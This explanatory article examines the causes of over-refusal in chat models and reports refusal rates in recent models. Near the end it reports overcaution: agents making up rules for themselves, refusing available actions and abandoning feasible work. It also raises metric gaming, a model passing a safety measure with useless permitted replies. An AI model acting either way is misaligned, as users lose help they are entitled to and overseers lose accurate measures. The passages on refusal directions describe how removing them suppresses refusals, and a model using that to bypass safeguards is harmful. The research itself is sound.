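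Lambert offers no experiment that separates these causes, but the XSTest results support the point about system prompts. Removing Llama 2's original system prompt roughly halved its refusals of safe prompts. The rest came from the model itself.

His point about guidelines is less of an alternative to the reward explanation, because guidelines for preference data affect the chatbot through the reward. The OpenAI chatbot refused every harmless prompt because of a mistake in the annotators' instructions, which reached the chatbot through the reward.

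A developer may knowingly accept extra refusals in return for fewer dangerous answers. Users would see the same refusals as they would after a scaling mistake, but the rewards would be working as intended.

### Harmless words in harmful examples

Suppose a training example pairs a refusal with a request for help making a fake testimonial video. Most of the request is harmless, including the phrases "can you help me" and "create a video". In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue that models learn to refuse in response to such phrases too, and call them refusal triggers.

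To test this, they had GPT-4o remove only the harmful part of each training request. A request for steps to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents became one for steps to open the cabinet and retrieve them legally. They then fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 that rarely refused requests, using the original harmful requests paired with refusals and ordinary requests paired with helpful answers. The model's refusal rate for the cleaned-up requests rose from 4% to 71%. For looser paraphrases that dropped some details, it rose from 2% to 45%.

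This training used no reward at all, so over-refusal does not require one.

Xue and colleagues then replaced about 22,000 ordinary requests with 248 harmless ones built from the cleaned-up versions. They tried both sets in supervised fine-tuning and in reinforcement learning, where PPO used a rule-based reward.

| Training and harmless data | School maths problems refused | Harmless JailbreakBench prompts refused | Hard OR-Bench prompts refused | Harmful SorryBench prompts answered |
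|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0% | 10% | 17% | 86% |
| Supervised, ordinary requests | 96% | 96% | 99.9% | 1% |
| Supervised, matched requests | 1% | 56% | 59% | 8% |
| Reinforcement learning, ordinary requests | 0% | 67% | 98% | 8% |
| Reinforcement learning, matched requests | 0% | 18% | 57% | 25% |

In the reinforcement learning runs, changing the harmless data while keeping the same type of reward cut refusals of harmless JailbreakBench prompts from 67% to 18%. But the share of harmful SorryBench prompts that the model answered tripled, so part of the gain may come from the model refusing less overall.

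The supervised run with ordinary requests is a poor baseline. The model refused 96% of school maths problems even though it had just been trained on 22,000 helpful answers, which suggests that the refusals dominated its training. The refusal counts are also rough, because they are based on phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot" and can miss evasive answers.

### How training on one prompt affects another

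Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, examined how this spread happens in supervised training. For a harmless prompt, let m be the log-probability of a refusal minus that of a helpful answer. A small training step on harmful prompts changes m by about

Δm ≈ η (g_refuse − g_answer) · h

Here η is the step size and h, which training follows downhill, is the average gradient from the harmful prompts. g_refuse and g_answer are the gradients that would train the model to refuse or to answer the harmless prompt, respectively. If h overlaps more with g_refuse than with g_answer, the step makes refusing the harmless prompt more likely, even though that prompt was not in the batch.

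Chen and colleagues found that the gradients from harmful prompts are very similar to one another. In Llama 2 7B, ten directions accounted for 78% of their squared size, compared with 29% for harmless prompts paired with helpful answers. Repetitive refusals explain only part of this, because the figure was 57% when the researchers paired harmless prompts with the same refusals.

Chen and colleagues then tested the formula on 200 harmless but dangerous-looking prompts that they had kept out of training. Across three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, it predicted that training on harmful prompts would favour refusing at least 70% to 84% of them. The predicted changes correlated only weakly with the measured ones (0.24 to 0.37), so the formula captures part of the effect. They do not claim that this effect is the only cause of over-refusal.

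Good examples can also outweigh the pull towards refusing. In one study, the training set contained 200 harmful prompts, 200 ordinary ones and 100 harmless lookalikes with helpful answers. Plain fine-tuning on this set raised the share of hard OR-Bench prompts that Llama 2 7B answered from 26% to 66%. The researchers' own method, GOAL, raised it to 77% without reducing safety. GOAL removes the part of the lookalikes' updates that lies along directions shared by harmful prompts, and trains the network to represent lookalikes and harmful prompts differently. In a blind comparison of 200 answers from each model, human judges found needless refusals in 21.5% after plain fine-tuning and 10% after GOAL.

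The evidence about internal representations is weaker. In plots of Llama 2 7B's internal activity, harmful prompts and harmless lookalikes were visibly separate at layer 13 of 32 and overlapped more in later layers. Such plots compress thousands of dimensions into a few, so the network may still separate prompts that overlap in the plots. Meta had also already trained the Llama 2 models with RLHF before these experiments, and the rewards used in that training may have contributed to the overlap.

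### One refusal direction or several

If a model produced every refusal in the same way, rewarding refusals on one topic could easily increase them on all others. Arditi and colleagues argued in 2024 that a single direction controls refusal. This direction is the difference between the model's average internal activity on prompts it should refuse and on prompts it should answer. Adding the direction to the model's activity makes it refuse more, and removing the direction makes it refuse less.

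In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of crime, hate speech, incomplete questions and harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Two directions typically had a similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. But adding any of them had much the same effect, raising refusals of harmful and harmless prompts together. Most of the figures come from strengths at which the models refused almost everything, so any two directions would appear to have the same effect, but the researchers describe a similar trade-off at lower strengths.

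Removing directions revealed more differences. The table gives the share of refused prompts that each model stopped refusing.

| Direction removed | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most effective of the 11 | 73.5% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| One calculated from a mixture of all 11 kinds | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

The results suggest that different kinds of refusal share a large common component but also have parts of their own. Rewarding a model for refusing weapons requests could therefore make it refuse more on other topics too, though not equally on all of them. Joad and colleagues also cite Kissane and colleagues (2024), who found that language models refuse some requests even before chat training. Rewards may therefore strengthen a tendency the model already has.

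### How the causes combine

The refusal formula treats each prompt separately, but in a real run updates on one prompt also affect others.

A rough calculation shows how the two effects add up. Suppose the reference model refuses each request with 10% probability, and β is 0.1. Training on dangerous requests adds 7 to their log-odds of refusal, which raises their refusal rate to 99%. A harmless request that closely resembles a dangerous one gets 40% of that increase in log-odds, and one with less in common gets 10%. The reward gap on each harmless request also raises or lowers that request's log-odds.

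| Rewards on the harmless request | Close lookalike refused | Less similar request refused |
|---|---|---|
| Answer leads by 0.3 | 8% | 1% |
| Tie | 65% | 18% |
| Refusal leads by 0.1 | 83% | 38% |

In the middle row, the chatbot refuses most lookalikes even though no reward favours refusing them. This may have happened with OpenAI's chatbot. In the top row, the reward favours answering strongly enough to cancel the carry-over. A wrong reward gap pushes the model towards refusing, and shared features determine which other prompts are affected.

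### Telling the causes apart

Developers can test for the different causes, and the tests are more informative together than alone.

| Test | Result if the rewards are at fault | Result if the cause lies elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Score refusals and helpful answers to harmless prompts with the reward model | Refusals score higher or about the same | Helpful answers lead clearly, but the chatbot still refuses |
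| Change one reward weight and keep the data fixed | Needless refusals rise and fall with the weight | They hardly change |
| Compare checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning | Needless refusals increase during reinforcement learning | They were already common before it |
| Remove the system prompt and filters | Needless refusals remain, though other training could also explain them | They largely disappear |

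The first test compares the rewards for answering and refusing, and it needs no retraining. Mu and colleagues found the near tie this way. The answers should come from the chatbot itself, because a polished example may score higher than anything the chatbot writes. The developer then has to compare the gap in rewards with β. Even if answering scores clearly higher, the rewards may still be to blame, because rewards on dangerous prompts can also affect how the chatbot responds to harmless ones.

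Chen and colleagues ran a supervised version of the second test on Llama 2 7B, lowering only the weight on harmful examples.

| Weight on harmful examples | Hard OR-Bench prompts refused | XSTest safe prompts refused | OKTest harmless prompts refused | Unsafe answers to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.0% | 10.2% | 7.7% | 2.1% |
| 0.75 | 32.4% | 9.8% | 4.0% | 6.4% |
| 0.5 | 31.4% | 10.2% | 3.3% | 12.2% |

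Halving the weight made unsafe answers almost six times as common but only slightly reduced refusals on two of the three tests. Too heavy a weight therefore did not cause most of this model's remaining over-refusal. However, the training set already included helpful answers to lookalikes, and the weight might have mattered more without them.

When the same test is done with rewards, a heavier safety weight also weakens the KL penalty, so the developer has to adjust β or rescale the total reward to change only the balance between the rewards. The developer also has to do several runs at each weight.

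For the third test, the best evidence comes from Mu and colleagues' smaller models, in which reinforcement learning increased needless refusals with one reward and reduced them with another. This comparison points to the reward much more strongly than a single before-and-after measurement would, because a rise during one run could also come from carry-over between prompts or from the way the optimiser normalises advantages.

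The fourth test can also show how the system prompt affects safety. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt than with no system prompt. A developer who removes a system prompt to reduce refusals should therefore measure unsafe answers too.

Comparing Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models comes close to testing whether filters cause a refusal. According to Exame's *Do fim do mundo ao próximo Claude* (2026), they are the same base model in different configurations. Fable has classifiers that block high-risk requests about cybersecurity and biology, and Mythos runs without some of them. If Mythos consistently answers a harmless request that Fable blocks, the filters are the likely cause, and changing the rewards would not help. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's filters wrongly block fewer requests than Fable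 5's did at launch, but are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

### Refusal rates in recent models

In developers' own tests, chatbots now rarely refuse harmless requests outright. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports that Claude Opus 4.1, released in 2025, refused 0.08% of harmless requests and responded safely to 98.76% of harmful ones. For Opus 4.5, the commentary *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety* quotes rates of 0.23% and 99.78%. The later model was safer but refused slightly more harmless requests, mostly on topics such as chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking.

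Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, describes over-refusal as rare. The model responded safely to single harmful requests slightly less often than Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. These tests use Anthropic's own prompts, so the rates can't be compared with those on OR-Bench's hard subset.

The trade-off is easier to see when models act as agents. Without the safeguards that Anthropic uses in its products, Opus 5.5 helped with harmless and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, but it also refused malicious requests least often. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5, by contrast, refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 on cybersecurity tasks in Claude Code, its coding tool, but also refused legitimate requests more often.

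OpenAI's published tests do not always measure over-refusal. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi points out that OpenAI's measures for conversations about mental health and self-harm count only whether GPT-5.5 broke the policy. A model could do well on such a measure by giving every distressed user a useless but permitted reply.

Single-question tests also miss agents that give up partway through a task. The Russian news report *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026) describes complaints in November about tasks that Claude left unfinished. Anthropic representative Edwin Arbus suggested that during long tasks Claude sometimes makes up rules for itself and follows them so strictly that it refuses available actions. Anthropic had seen the same behaviour in models without its latest training changes, including Opus 5.5, so those changes are unlikely to be the only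 cause.

In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.2 also stopped work on open-ended research tasks without running an experiment in 63% of medium-difficulty sessions. In repeated programming tests, it left feasible work unfinished in 6% to 13% of medium- and high-difficulty sessions, compared with 4% for Fable 5.1. Changing the instructions and the software that manages the agent could reduce the early stops, so the deployment settings are at least part of the cause, but the rewards may also contribute.

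Outsiders cannot trace any of these rates to reward settings. They would need the reward model to compare its scores, the training data and code to retrain with one reward weight changed, and the earlier checkpoints to see what reinforcement learning changed. Comparing one release with the next doesn't isolate the effect of the rewards, because several of these usually change at once. Users can sometimes run a closed model without a system prompt, but they can't switch off the developer's filters, which can also affect the rates.

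Developers can also change a model's behaviour without users noticing. In the first two days after Fable 5's launch in June 2026, Anthropic applied hidden restrictions to some requests about developing advanced language models. These could involve altering prompts, adjusting the network's internal activity or further tuning its parameters. Anthropic estimated that the restrictions affected about 0.03% of traffic. It dropped them on 10 June, and Arbus later called them a mistake. Because users saw no warning, those who received a poor answer as a result of the restrictions could easily have blamed the model's training.
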